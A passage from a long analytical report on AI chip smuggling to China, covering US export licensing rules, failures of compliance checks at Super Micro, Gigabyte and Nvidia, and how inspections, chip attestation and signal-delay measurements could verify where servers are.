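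Congress has since given BIS an extra $44 million for enforcement and related work, including funding for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. This brought its budget for fiscal year 2026 to about $235 million. The administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal year 2027, according to Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*. That would double the workforce, but Congress may grant less. New officers take time to hire and train, so the 2026 increase probably did little to improve checks that year.

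### Licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil

Since November 2026, licensing officers have had to review sales of advanced chips and servers to these five countries, and transfers within them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the five have a higher than normal risk of diversion, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Holland & Knight notes that the United Arab Emirates has a similar requirement, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved parties.

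The main exception is that chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States need no licence, even in the five countries, if the exporter reports the transaction. Morrison Foerster notes a smaller exception, a conditional 30-day grace period for goods that were already on their way.

BIS will judge applications case by case, considering how well the destination country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. BIS has also warned that it may act against countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions. A government that is slow to arrange an end-use check may now be harming its own data centres' applications, so it has more reason to help than before.

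The rule also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 94 servers with eight chips each. Suppliers of chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, don't need the licence if they file a report.

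BIS also reinterpreted an older rule. According to Holland & Knight, it now says that the existing ban on sales "for" Chinese companies always covered deals in which such a company was the direct or indirect purchaser, even if the declared user was someone else. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past deployments contestable. If BIS's reading holds, the alleged Chinese money behind Flying Tiger's order would have been enough to require a licence, regardless of who ran the servers or where they were.

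A smuggler who declares Thailand as the destination now has to apply for a licence, and officers from several agencies can question his account and ask for a pre-licence check. His signed application also stays on file with the US government, so investigators can later compare it with the seller's records and the customs entries. I think this is a real improvement, but the evidence is still mostly documents. Flying Tiger's end-user statement gave a real data centre's address and allegedly satisfied Nvidia and Super Micro, and a reviewer in Washington would have had less chance than either company to see inside the data centre.

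A smuggler can also falsely claim the exception for American companies, and a company in the United States is cheap to set up. Gerut recounts a Florida case in which prosecutors alleged that a sham property business in Tampa served as a front for sending 400 A100 chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. EconoTimes reports that the business, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. To use the exception, such a front would also have to hide any Chinese owner, and the exporter's report would give BIS a name to investigate. Alternatively, the smuggler can falsely declare a country outside the five, such as Taiwan or Japan, the two countries on the papers for Flying Tiger's last shipment.

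Even a genuine permit is little evidence of where a server is a year later. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a rack of servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and a Gigabyte serial number had turned up in a Shanghai data centre, where it was security for a loan. According to UDN, a warranty database linked the serial number to Gigabyte. Gigabyte said it had obtained an export permit and sent the rack to a Malaysian customer as a sample in late 2025. It did not know whether the rack was in Shanghai, and said it would also be a victim if the customer had resold it. If the report is right, the clue came from a Chinese loan, which licensing officers would have had no reason to examine.

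### How many chips get through?

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, and published estimates have very wide ranges. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They worked largely from press reports and other traces of the trade, and their range is so wide because the result depends heavily on how much of the trade they judge those traces to represent.

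In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and people in the trade that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in about three months. The estimate includes only deals for which the reporters found evidence. It may overlap with the $510 million worth of servers in the New York case, so the two sums can't safely be added.

Dividing the chips in prosecuted cases by one of these estimates does not give a reliable detection rate, because the estimates vary so widely. In the Lui case, the alleged Malaysian payments to Earthmade could have bought about 600 servers in 2024, which would hold about 5,000 chips. That is half of all the chips smuggled that year on the lowest estimate, about 4 percent on the median, and less than 2 percent if the true number was 300,000.

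The number of prosecuted cases is unreliable too, because cases come to light late, as Lui's did. Gerut describes three men who allegedly tried to order 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. Authorities charged them only in March 2026. Company compliance controls stopped that order and a later attempt to buy 500, so the case would add more than a thousand servers to a count of detected smuggling even though none were exported. David Rybicki, a lawyer who works on such investigations, told Gerut that most take years to develop. Some of the smuggling of 2025 and 2026 will therefore not reach the court records until 2028 or later.

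The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the present administration, but they don't say how many chips were involved. They also cite an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties across all export control cases. Gerut puts BIS's penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology for China at nearly $420 million in the year to May 2026. About $347 million of that came from Applied Materials and Cadence, in cases over chipmaking equipment and chip design technology rather than smuggled GPUs.

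## What can manufacturers check, and why did their checks fail?

Manufacturers can stop smugglers on their own. In October 2023, compliance controls stopped three men who allegedly tried to order 750 servers. Similar controls failed to stop Flying Tiger and Company-1. Still, a manufacturer is better placed than any customs officer to stop smugglers, because it knows the serial number of every machine and the name on every invoice, and it can refuse a customer without having to prove anything.

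### From the first enquiry to a refusal

Gigabyte described its procedure at a press conference on 30 November 2026. It collects a new customer's details and checks who owns the company. Since early 2026 it has used a system for this that traces three to four layers of shareholders to look for Chinese owners, according to UDN. Gigabyte says US government agencies also use the system. Gigabyte also looks for connections among directors and sends engineers to assess the customer's site, according to udn's *出貨馬來西亞伺服器機櫃樣本出現上海 技嘉：GB300出口符規定*.

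Ownership checks can work only if someone does them before the sale. Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and Nvidia approved it within four days, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Its original parent was 7Road, a Chinese games company, so checking the parent company would have revealed a Chinese owner. Nvidia may have been free to ignore this, because the US licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad dates only from November 2023. But four days gave Nvidia very little time to learn what a new company intended to do with its chips.

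Customers must also sign a promise not to send the goods on to a restricted place. Gigabyte rewrites the promise when the US rules change, and it now asks data centres for copies of their rental contracts, which may have the prices blacked out but must show who will use the machines. If a customer breaks the promise, Gigabyte can stop deliveries and sue. That threat matters to a company with a business to lose, but much less to a front company that expects to place one order and disappear.

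The rental contracts matter because a genuine buyer can still be buying for somebody else. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* relays a 2025 report that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, paid about $100 million for 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips after signing up a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, to use them. PC Gamer writes that the racks went to China, but export lawyers told the Journal that the deal complied with US rules, which makes sense only if the racks stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech used them remotely. In that case, an inspector would have found every machine in its place.

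When a server maker has finished its own checks, it passes the customer to Nvidia. An unnamed source at a server maker, cited by UDN, said that Nvidia makes the final decision on who joins the whitelist and whose orders come first. This may be why reports disagree about whether Flying Tiger was on Nvidia's list or Super Micro's. The source also said that Nvidia has its own criteria. For example, when the big cloud companies were designing their own chips, Nvidia wanted to build up the neoclouds, younger companies that rent out AI computing power, so it supplied them first. If that is right, Nvidia has used the whitelist for commercial purposes as well as for screening, and the customers it favoured for commercial reasons were those with the shortest records.

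Nvidia has since tightened the list. *Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that the company had removed more than half of its previous customers in Asia and stepped up its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan. Nvidia did so under pressure from Washington. It sent field inspectors and telephoned customers to find out whether their businesses were genuine, according to *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026). The companies it removed are not necessarily smugglers, and they can reapply if they make changes. But Nvidia had been selling to dozens or hundreds of firms that either could not pass these checks or had not yet been through them.

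As a last resort, a manufacturer can stop selling to a customer. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed after somebody blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. (He and Alice Huang are not related.) The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that, after the November rule, Nvidia also told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If so, Nvidia has considerable power over what server makers sell.

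### One rack in Shanghai

Jensen Huang once claimed that Nvidia's Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, is two metres high and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Bloomberg traced one to Shanghai, where it was reportedly in a data centre with links to Alice Huang.

The rack was security for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million, from Shanghai Innovation Bank to a company called Shanghai Shuoyao. The bank's filings with Chinese regulators gave the rack's serial number. The public warranty database linked that number to Gigabyte and to a model name that matched a GB300 rack. Gigabyte would not tell the reporters who had bought the rack, citing company policy. It identified the machine as the sample it had sent to Malaysia with an export permit only after the story appeared, according to World Journal's *彭博追查Nvidia GB300流入中國 技嘉：流程合法合規*.

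Gigabyte has not said which government issued the permit, but it was presumably Taiwan, since a sale to Malaysia then needed no US licence. If so, one GB300 rack bound for Malaysia needed a Taiwanese permit, but only weeks later Flying Tiger's servers began leaving for Indonesia, apparently without one.

The trace proves that the serial number is real, that Gigabyte sold the machine to a customer in Malaysia, and that a borrower in Shanghai later gave the same number to a bank, but it does not quite prove that the rack is in Shanghai. Gigabyte's spokesman, Vincent Liu, asked whether the machine was there or only its number. A dishonest borrower could copy a number from a label or a photograph and pledge a machine it never owned.

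The simple explanation is still by far the most likely. A bank has its own reasons to check that its collateral exists, and other records point to the same site. A second company there, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server in its loan papers. Companies linked to Alice Huang have used up to $270 million worth of AI equipment, much of it at the same data centre, to raise money, according to Chinese central bank records cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The $14 million loan also looks too big for one rack. It is more than four times the roughly $3.1 million that Indosat paid for each of its slightly older racks, so the bank probably took other machines as security too.

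Nobody has explained how the rack travelled, who sent it or whether the Malaysian customer knew. The customer may have resold the rack honestly to a company that then smuggled it. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed moved Nvidia hardware to the site, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Gigabyte declined to say whether Megaspeed is a customer, although shipping records list a Gigabyte subsidiary among the suppliers of Megaspeed's Indonesian company.

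The trace also depended on luck. Shanghai Kezhan's papers list 32 servers with H200 chips and model names that begin with Gigabyte's prefix, but no serial numbers, so the reporters could not trace them. They did find a May 2025 customs record for an $11 million shipment flown from Malaysia to Shanghai for the same company. It described the goods as "storage chassis" at $264,108 each, under the product code for computing servers. That works out to about 42 machines, each priced close to the $282,000 that Lui paid for an H100 server.

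Gigabyte could have questioned the Malaysian buyer earlier, based on its own records. Liu said the buyer was a fairly new customer, later shipments to it had been small, and it accounted for a single-digit percentage of revenue. One percent of Gigabyte's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would be about NT$4 billion, or $125 million, the price of some 40 racks. The customer may also have bought ordinary servers, and Liu did not say which period he meant. But a customer of that size is worth a visit, and Gigabyte has not said whether anybody went to see the sample after delivery.

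### Super Micro investigates itself

In 2006, long before AI servers, Super Micro pleaded guilty in a federal court to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran, as Gerut (2026) recounts in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*. Servers and parts went to Iran through a distributor in Dubai six times between 2001 and 2003. Officials said that the company's senior director of strategic sales knew or had reason to know of the embargo, and that Super Micro had wrongly declared that it needed no licence. It paid three penalties totalling $454,727, less than Lui paid for two H100 servers. The sentencing memo called the fines "sufficient to deter other companies from committing similar crimes."

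Like the New York case, the 2006 case involved a third country, a false claim about licences and somebody senior in sales. The resemblance is weak evidence of who was guilty in 2024. Officials accused none of the founders in 2006, and New York prosecutors have not accused the company. The old case is more useful as evidence about compliance programmes. Super Micro set one up before the government brought its charges, so it had been running one for almost two decades when Company-1 began to order.

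Supermicro has also investigated itself twice in recent years. In 2024, after its auditor EY resigned, a board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion, according to *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026). The alleged scheme was under way at the time, according to the dates prosecutors give. It isn't public whether any of the 11 transactions was a sale to Company-1. The review also recommended replacing the chief financial officer "immediately", but he still had the job 20 months later.

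The second investigation followed the New York indictment. Two independent directors led it, with a law firm and forensic accountants. Supermicro (2026) announced on 20 August that the team had found no evidence that "any current member of senior management" knew of the alleged scheme, and that the company had not "directly" sold controlled products to "known" restricted parties or locations. Both findings could be correct even if prosecutors prove everything they allege, because Liaw was a member of senior management until March, and Company-1 stood between Super Micro and the Chinese buyers and hid them in its paperwork. The findings are also compatible with procurement records in which Reuters found four Chinese universities, two of them linked to the Chinese military, buying Super Micro servers with restricted chips, as The Standard's *Super Micro begins independent probe after criminal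 case against co-founder, others* reported in April.

Super Micro dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development, and disciplined others, for breaking its policies or code of conduct. It did not say how many. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro fires several employees following investigation* points out that none of them worked in compliance, and the company said its compliance staff had acted in good faith.

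That is hard to reconcile with the indictment as Gerut summarises it. The "friendly" auditor allegedly worked for Super Micro and carried out an earlier audit, in late 2024. During the stricter audit of August 2025, a compliance worker was allegedly away "enjoying entertainment" at Company-1's expense. These people may have left before the investigation ended, or the investigators may not have believed the allegation. Super Micro should have said which. Its announcement also did not mention the federal grand jury subpoena or the Taiwanese inquiry. Four days later, prosecutors in Keelung indicted two Super Micro managers.

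Jensen Huang had criticised Super Micro in May, when Taiwan detained the first three suspects. "Ultimately Super Micro has to run their own company," he told reporters in Taipei, adding that he hoped it would improve its compliance, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia CEO Urges Super Micro To Tighten Up On Compliance*. He said that Nvidia was rigorous in explaining the rules to its partners. Super Micro replied that it carried out checks before and after shipment, in line with Nvidia's. Huang's criticism looks weaker after the Keelung indictment because, if the allegations are right, Nvidia took part in the check that failed.

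### Why the checks failed

Sales bonuses are the most obvious explanation. Prosecutors say two of Super Micro's Taiwanese managers earned bonuses on Flying Tiger's order, and everyone the company admits to disciplining worked on the side of the business that sells or supports its products. Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!", referring to the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline. Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in fiscal 2024, when it spent $99.7 million, and it later spent more than twenty times as much.

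But bonuses can't be the whole explanation. UDN lists no gain for the Nvidia manager, and Super Micro's compliance staff had the power to hold Company-1's shipments and used it. The sales side did more damage by controlling what the checkers saw. Managers allegedly picked the auditor, supplied the leases and wrote the email to California. Paying salespeople differently would not have changed this. Letting someone with no interest in the sale choose the inspector and the inspection date would have helped more.

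The conflict of interest also reaches above the sales department. Jensen Huang has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, and told the senators that he had reported it to neither Nvidia's board nor the government. He denied giving her sensitive company information. No public evidence shows that the relationship affected how Nvidia treated Megaspeed, but a compliance officer who doubted that customer would have had a difficult conversation with the chief executive. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him more broadly of boosting profits for years at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He insisted that Nvidia had complied with every export law. The company is now creating the post of chief compliance officer, which will report to the board as well as to him.

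Distributors hiding the source of the buyer's money only partly explains why manufacturers' checks failed. Albatron's advance concealed Flying Tiger's Chinese funding, and Earthmade stood between the manufacturer and Malaysia. But in the New York case, Company-1 bought directly from Super Micro and paid about $2.5 billion, and nobody has suggested that a distributor hid anything. A seller could have asked how a company that had recently spent under $100 million a year got the money. Searching three or four layers of shareholders would not answer this, because the money could come from lenders or from customers who pay in advance, and they are not shareholders. Ownership can also be hard to verify. NeXPower Japan owns most of Shanghai Kezhan, but when Bloomberg's reporters visited NeXPower Japan's registered address in Tokyo, staff would not confirm that it was the right office.

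The Shanghai rack fits a third explanation, that the checks end at delivery. Gigabyte screened the customer, obtained a permit and a signed promise, and then apparently learned nothing more until reporters called. Flying Tiger's servers also left Taiwan after the only inspection anyone has described. But Company-1 remained a customer after two company audits and a government visit, all after delivery. More visits would have helped in Taiwan and probably in Malaysia, but in the New York case they produced more paperwork recording the servers as present.

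In all three cases, nobody seems to have had the job of comparing what was seen with what was sold. The only public count from the August 2025 audit, 2,107 servers, comes from a man who had helped stage the display. According to the indictment, Sun gave that figure in a text message telling Liaw that the audit of three warehouses had gone smoothly. Super Micro's ledger had the number of machines sold, and each machine had a serial number. In Taiwan, somebody needed to compare the power in one room with an order for 130 servers. In Gigabyte's case, the missing comparison was between a list of one machine and what was on the customer's floor.

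Prosecutors write indictments to convict the defendants, so they may leave out an employee who compared the lists and raised the alarm. Somebody at Super Micro had a reason to put holds on Company-1, but Super Micro kept taking Company-1's orders, and Liaw allegedly placed new ones days after the audit. Whoever compares the lists also needs the power to block the next sale until they get a satisfactory answer, even when the customer accounts for a twentieth of the company's revenue.

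### Who should follow a server after the sale?

Server makers think tracing resold machines is not their job. Someone in the industry told UDN that tracking machines after sale was impractical and that companies could not be expected to limit themselves beyond what the law required. The same person said that tracing resales and deciding who was an acceptable customer was a matter between governments. Others in the supply chain said Nvidia was best able to trace a resold server once it went online. Gigabyte's Liu compared his company to a food producer, which can control its ingredients and process but can't promise that no accident will ever happen.

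This is partly fair, because a manufacturer has no right to enter a customer's building unless the contract gives it one, and it has no police powers when a customer lies. After one resale, it may not know whom to ask. Huang told the senators that chips went astray "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer".

The claim that tracking is impractical is much weaker. A manufacturer can find out that a server has been missing for a year without tracking it every hour. Super Micro says it already does checks after shipment, and Nvidia says it will keep doing them, which suggests that both find them possible. The checks are also cheap. If an engineer's trip to Malaysia costs $5,000, that is less than 0.2 percent of the price of a $3.1 million rack. Gigabyte matched the serial number to its customer within three days of the story coming out. It could have asked that customer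 to prove it had the machine at any time in the previous year, before sending more.

The second argument, that a company can't restrict itself beyond the law, better describes the incentives. A server maker that insists on annual inspections may lose customers to one that doesn't. That is a reason for a common rule, which a government or Nvidia could impose. Nvidia already decides who gets its chips, so it could make the inspections a condition of supply for every server maker.

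Governments have been asking the companies for help. On 30 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share what it knows about them, so that his officials can watch for re-exports. The Rakyat Post reports that Malaysia admits to having no specific law against physical re-exports of chips, which is hard to reconcile with the permit it has required since July 2025. Either way, its officers can't check a buyer whose name they don't have. After the US administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a former Commerce Department official told the Journal that the government was "pushing it on the companies to do their own due diligence." Under the November rule, the government takes back some of that work for five countries, but licensing still happens before the sale.

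No party to this dispute can check exports alone. The server maker knows which machine went to which customer, the government can compel answers and punish lies, and Nvidia can request evidence from the chips themselves. On the day of Gigabyte's press conference, Nvidia accepted part of the responsibility by announcing that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits.

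The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Company-1 alone may have bought 40,000 to 72,000 GPUs, if each of its servers held eight. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a customer that ignores it, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership*. As announced, the requirement also applies only to neoclouds, while Flying Tiger sold servers.

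## What would an inspection have to test to catch a dummy server?

An inspector who faces 2,000 servers can learn a great deal from testing a few dozen, provided that he picks them himself and that a dummy would fail the test. Suppose that a share *f* of the machines are dummies, that the test exposes a dummy with probability *s*, and that the inspector picks *n* machines at random. The chance that he finds at least one dummy is about

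1 − (1 − f·s)^n.

If 100 of the 2,000 machines are dummies (f = 0.05) and the test is perfect (s = 1), 58 random checks have a 1 − 0.95^58, or about 95 percent, chance of finding at least one. If half the machines are dummies, five checks have about a 97 percent chance. In the New York case, prosecutors allege thousands of dummies, and the only public count from the August 2025 audit is 2,107 machines. Nearly every machine the auditors saw may therefore have been a replica, in which case one good test would probably have been enough.

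The number of checks needed depends on the share of dummies and hardly at all on warehouse size. If 5 percent of 20,000 servers are dummies, the inspector still needs only about 58 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding one. Small thefts are harder to find. If a customer replaces 20 of 2,000 servers, 58 checks have a 44 percent chance of finding a dummy, and reaching 95 percent takes about 300. At $400,000 a server, those 20 machines would be worth $8 million.

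If an inspector only reads serial numbers, and somebody has moved the stickers from real servers to dummies, s is zero and reading all 2,000 stickers is no more useful than reading five. If a test exposes half of the dummies it is used on, 58 checks would give a 77 percent chance of catching at least one, and 118 would give 95 percent. But these figures assume that each check succeeds or fails independently. If the replicas are all alike, and the inspector either can or can't tell them from real servers, checks after the first few add little.

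The inspector also has to choose which servers to check from the seller's sales ledger, rather than from those on the floor. Suppose a customer bought 5,000 servers, sent 3,000 to China and shows the other 2,000, all genuine. Every machine on the floor will pass. If the inspector draws serial numbers at random from the ledger and asks to see those machines, each draw has a 60 percent chance of naming a missing one, and three draws have about a 94 percent chance of naming at least one.

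*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains why BIS has no such list of its own. BIS has quantities from licence applications and export filings, but these are running totals of shipments and don't show what a site holds now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data centres that BIS has approved under its Validated End User programme must keep them, and they report twice a year.

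### Tests that are harder to stage

The tests below run from the easiest to stage to the hardest.

| Test | What somebody would need to fake it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read the label | The original sticker or a good copy | Whether the machine is a server at all |
| Open the case | Parts that look right, such as old or broken boards | Whether the parts work |
| Switch it on | A cheap computer inside that starts and lists false hardware | Whether the listed GPUs exist |
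| Run the inspector's own program | GPUs about as fast as the declared ones | Whose machine it is |
| Ask the chip for cryptographic proof of identity | The genuine chip or a copy of its secret key | Where the chip is, if the machine is on a network |

Avellar and Grunewald drew their advice to inspectors partly from the New York indictment. They want customers to provide in advance the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors, and inspectors to check the credentials on arrival. This is aimed at people like Sun, who allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant. They also want inspectors to check the stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment works. The advice on stickers is the weakest part, because a hair dryer is used to soften the glue so that the sticker comes off whole.

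Opening the case would expose an empty shell in minutes, and weighing the crate might too. Neither check would catch a real server whose GPUs had been replaced with worthless boards of the same size and weight.

Switching on an AI server takes a heavy power supply that a warehouse may not have, so a customer can reasonably refuse to unpack and wire up 58 new machines on the spot. The inspector can still choose the serial numbers during the visit, seal those boxes, and ask the customer to install the machines in a data centre within a few days. A customer with dummies would then have to find real servers with the right identities in that time.

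Once a server runs, the inspector can run a calculation he brought himself on it and time it. A cheap GPU will be too slow, and a meter at the plug will show too little power. He has to unplug the network cable first, because otherwise the machine could send the calculation to a faster one elsewhere and display the answer.

Genuine servers also fail sometimes. If 2 percent of an honest customer's servers don't start, an inspector who tries 58 has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one that fails. A server that won't start is therefore a reason to open the case, but only what the inspector finds inside can justify an accusation.

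### How a chip proves its identity

Speed reveals what class of chip is in the server. It doesn't reveal whether this is the chip that the manufacturer sold to this customer. For that, the inspector can use remote attestation, a cryptographic reply by which a chip proves its identity to a distant checker. In outline it works like this:

1. During manufacture, the chip receives a secret key that it never gives out, and a certificate in which Nvidia vouches for the matching public key.
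2. The checker sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
3. The chip measures its own firmware and settings, then signs the measurements and the random number with its secret key.
4. The checker uses the certificate to verify the signature. A replica has no key and can't sign, and a recording of an old reply contains the wrong number.
5. The checker compares the measurements with reference values, and the chip's identity with the seller's records.

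Nvidia offers a version of this in Fleet Intelligence. As Nvidia describes it, software on the customer's server collects the measurements, which are signed using the GPU's own certificates. An Nvidia service compares them with reference files the company creates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. Customers can run the check daily or on demand.

A pass in that system means the GPU is genuine and nobody has altered its configuration. A smuggled GPU in Shanghai could also pass. To catch diversion, somebody also has to look up which customer bought the chip and compare that with who has it now. Nvidia's description of the service doesn't mention this comparison, though the company is in a good position to make it.

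A dummy server could still pass the signature check. GPUs usually can't communicate directly with a distant checker, so the server's ordinary processor passes the messages on. A replica with a cheap computer inside could forward the inspector's random number over the internet to the real server in China and return a valid signature. An inspector on site can prevent this by disconnecting the machine from the network and checking the signature on their own laptop.

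A thief who extracted the secret key would not need the relay. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract the key, and propose recognising each GPU by its physical quirks instead. The simplified program in the paper makes the processing units inside a GPU race to raise a shared counter by one, and each unit records the number it reached. Tiny differences between chips change which units get there first, so the list of results works like a fingerprint. A starting value sets which threads take part and how long each one waits, so a checker could presumably change it every time to make old recordings useless.

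The fingerprinting method re-identified GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Telling apart the 40,000 or more chips that Company-1 may have bought would be much harder, and each fingerprint would also have to stay recognizable after years of heat. For now, fingerprinting is a promising addition to keys.

Older chips are a more immediate problem. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but it offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It could therefore attest the B200 and B300 servers in the New York and Taiwanese cases, but not the H100s and H200s that smugglers allegedly bought in Los Angeles and Texas. An official told Reuters that Nvidia was examining options for its older chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

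### Measuring distance by delay

If the checker is far away, he can't pull out the network cable, but he can time the reply. Suppose a customer says that a server is in Kuala Lumpur. A landmark server, which is a computer whose position the checker knows, stands in the same city and sends the chip 20 signals in a row. The fastest signed reply comes back after 4 milliseconds. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal had to go out and back, so the chip is at most

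4 ms ÷ 2 × 200 km/ms = 400 km

away. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and a reply from there would take at least 37.5 milliseconds. Even over an imaginary link as fast as light in empty space, at 300 kilometres per millisecond, it would take 25. So the chip that signed the reply is not in Shanghai. It might be in Singapore, which is within the 400 kilometres.

The checker uses the fastest of the 20 replies because network traffic can only slow a signal down. For the same reason, a slow reply proves little. A 40-millisecond reply would be expected from Shanghai, but it could also come from a server in Kuala Lumpur with a bad connection. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* describes timing signals from British Columbia to Microsoft's nearest cloud centres, where the delays were long enough to allow for distances reaching across the Pacific. The calculation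 used the full round-trip time instead of half, which exaggerates the effect, but slow routes are a real problem.

Adding landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be. Each landmark's round-trip time puts the chip within a circle on the map, and the chip has to be where all the circles overlap. Any claimed location outside the overlap is false. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) applies this to rented GPUs, whose users otherwise have only the cloud provider's word for where the machines are. In its test, 169 landmarks responded, and one reported a round trip of under a millisecond from a registered location so far away that this was physically impossible. Somebody had registered that landmark in the wrong place, so the landmarks' own positions need checking too.

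The idea of using delay measurements against chip smuggling comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Washington think tank that also published Avellar and Grunewald's paper. The report favours delay over satellite positioning, which is more precise but easier to fake. GPS signals also often can't get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

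A later, unsigned paper, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out a procedure in which landmarks first time signals to one another to learn how delay relates to distance in each region, since cables take detours and signals rarely come near the speed limit. They then estimate a chip's position from several delays. The paper cites work that located ordinary computers on the internet to within about 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. The American result comes from *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which reached that precision for a large fraction of the area it covered. Locating chips may be harder in Southeast Asia, because some countries there route domestic traffic through a neighbouring country.

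The two ways of turning delay into distance differ in how easy they are to cheat. If the checker assumes the normal, slow speed of a region's network, an operator with a private direct cable can make a chip look closer than it is. If the checker assumes the speed of light, no cable can do this, but the circles in which the chip could be are larger. Adding delay makes a chip look farther away, so it can hide a chip's location but can't make a chip elsewhere appear to be in Malaysia. An honest operator who keeps getting slow results can ask for a closer landmark, and refusing one is a good reason for a visit.

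Taiwan is a hard case because the Chinese city of Fuzhou is only about 250 kilometres from Taipei. A reply from Fuzhou could arrive in 2.5 milliseconds, and ordinary traffic within Taiwan may well take longer. The unsigned paper recommends especially dense landmarks in Taiwan, and possibly satellite receivers that use authenticated signals at data centres near such borders. Shanghai would be much easier to rule out as a chip's location, because it is about 690 kilometres from Taipei.

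A stolen key defeats these network checks, because a computer in Kuala Lumpur that holds a copy can answer promptly for a chip in Shanghai. Tee and Happel therefore want the landmark to test the hardware as well. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes an engineer at the chip-security company Rambus who thinks the problem can be solved if the connection is authenticated. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats such network measurements as insufficient alone and as a complement to other checks.

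### Borrowed, silent and departing servers

A customer who has sold his servers can borrow real ones for the day of the visit. A functional test would not catch this, because the borrowed servers will start and run any program at full speed. Their labels will also be genuine, though from different machines than the ones he bought. An inspector can catch the substitution by reading the chips' identities and comparing them with the ledger. The same check works against a customer with several sites who shows the same servers twice. The August 2025 audit allegedly covered three warehouses, and an auditor who visits them one after another and only counts machines could count some of them three times if they are moved between visits.

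Measuring signal delay can't locate a server that is switched off, and that includes every server in a warehouse or on a ship. Avellar and Grunewald say the method would not detect diversion in transit. Company-1's purchases were supposedly in storage, so the lack of any report from the software would not have looked wrong. The sensible remedy is to require every chip to report from its declared site within, say, 90 days of delivery, and to make inquiries when one doesn't. The servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 would have missed that deadline around the time the auditors came, and would have been months overdue when the Commerce Department's officer arrived in December. An honest buyer whose building is late could ask for an extension, and would then expect a visit.

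A chip can also be removed the day after it passes inspection. Repeat visits shorten the time it can be missing unnoticed, and short notice makes each visit harder to stage. If the inspector also names the serial numbers only on arrival, the customer has to relabel every dummy beforehand. Two people relabelling 240 a day between them would finish only 480 of 2,107 dummies in two days.

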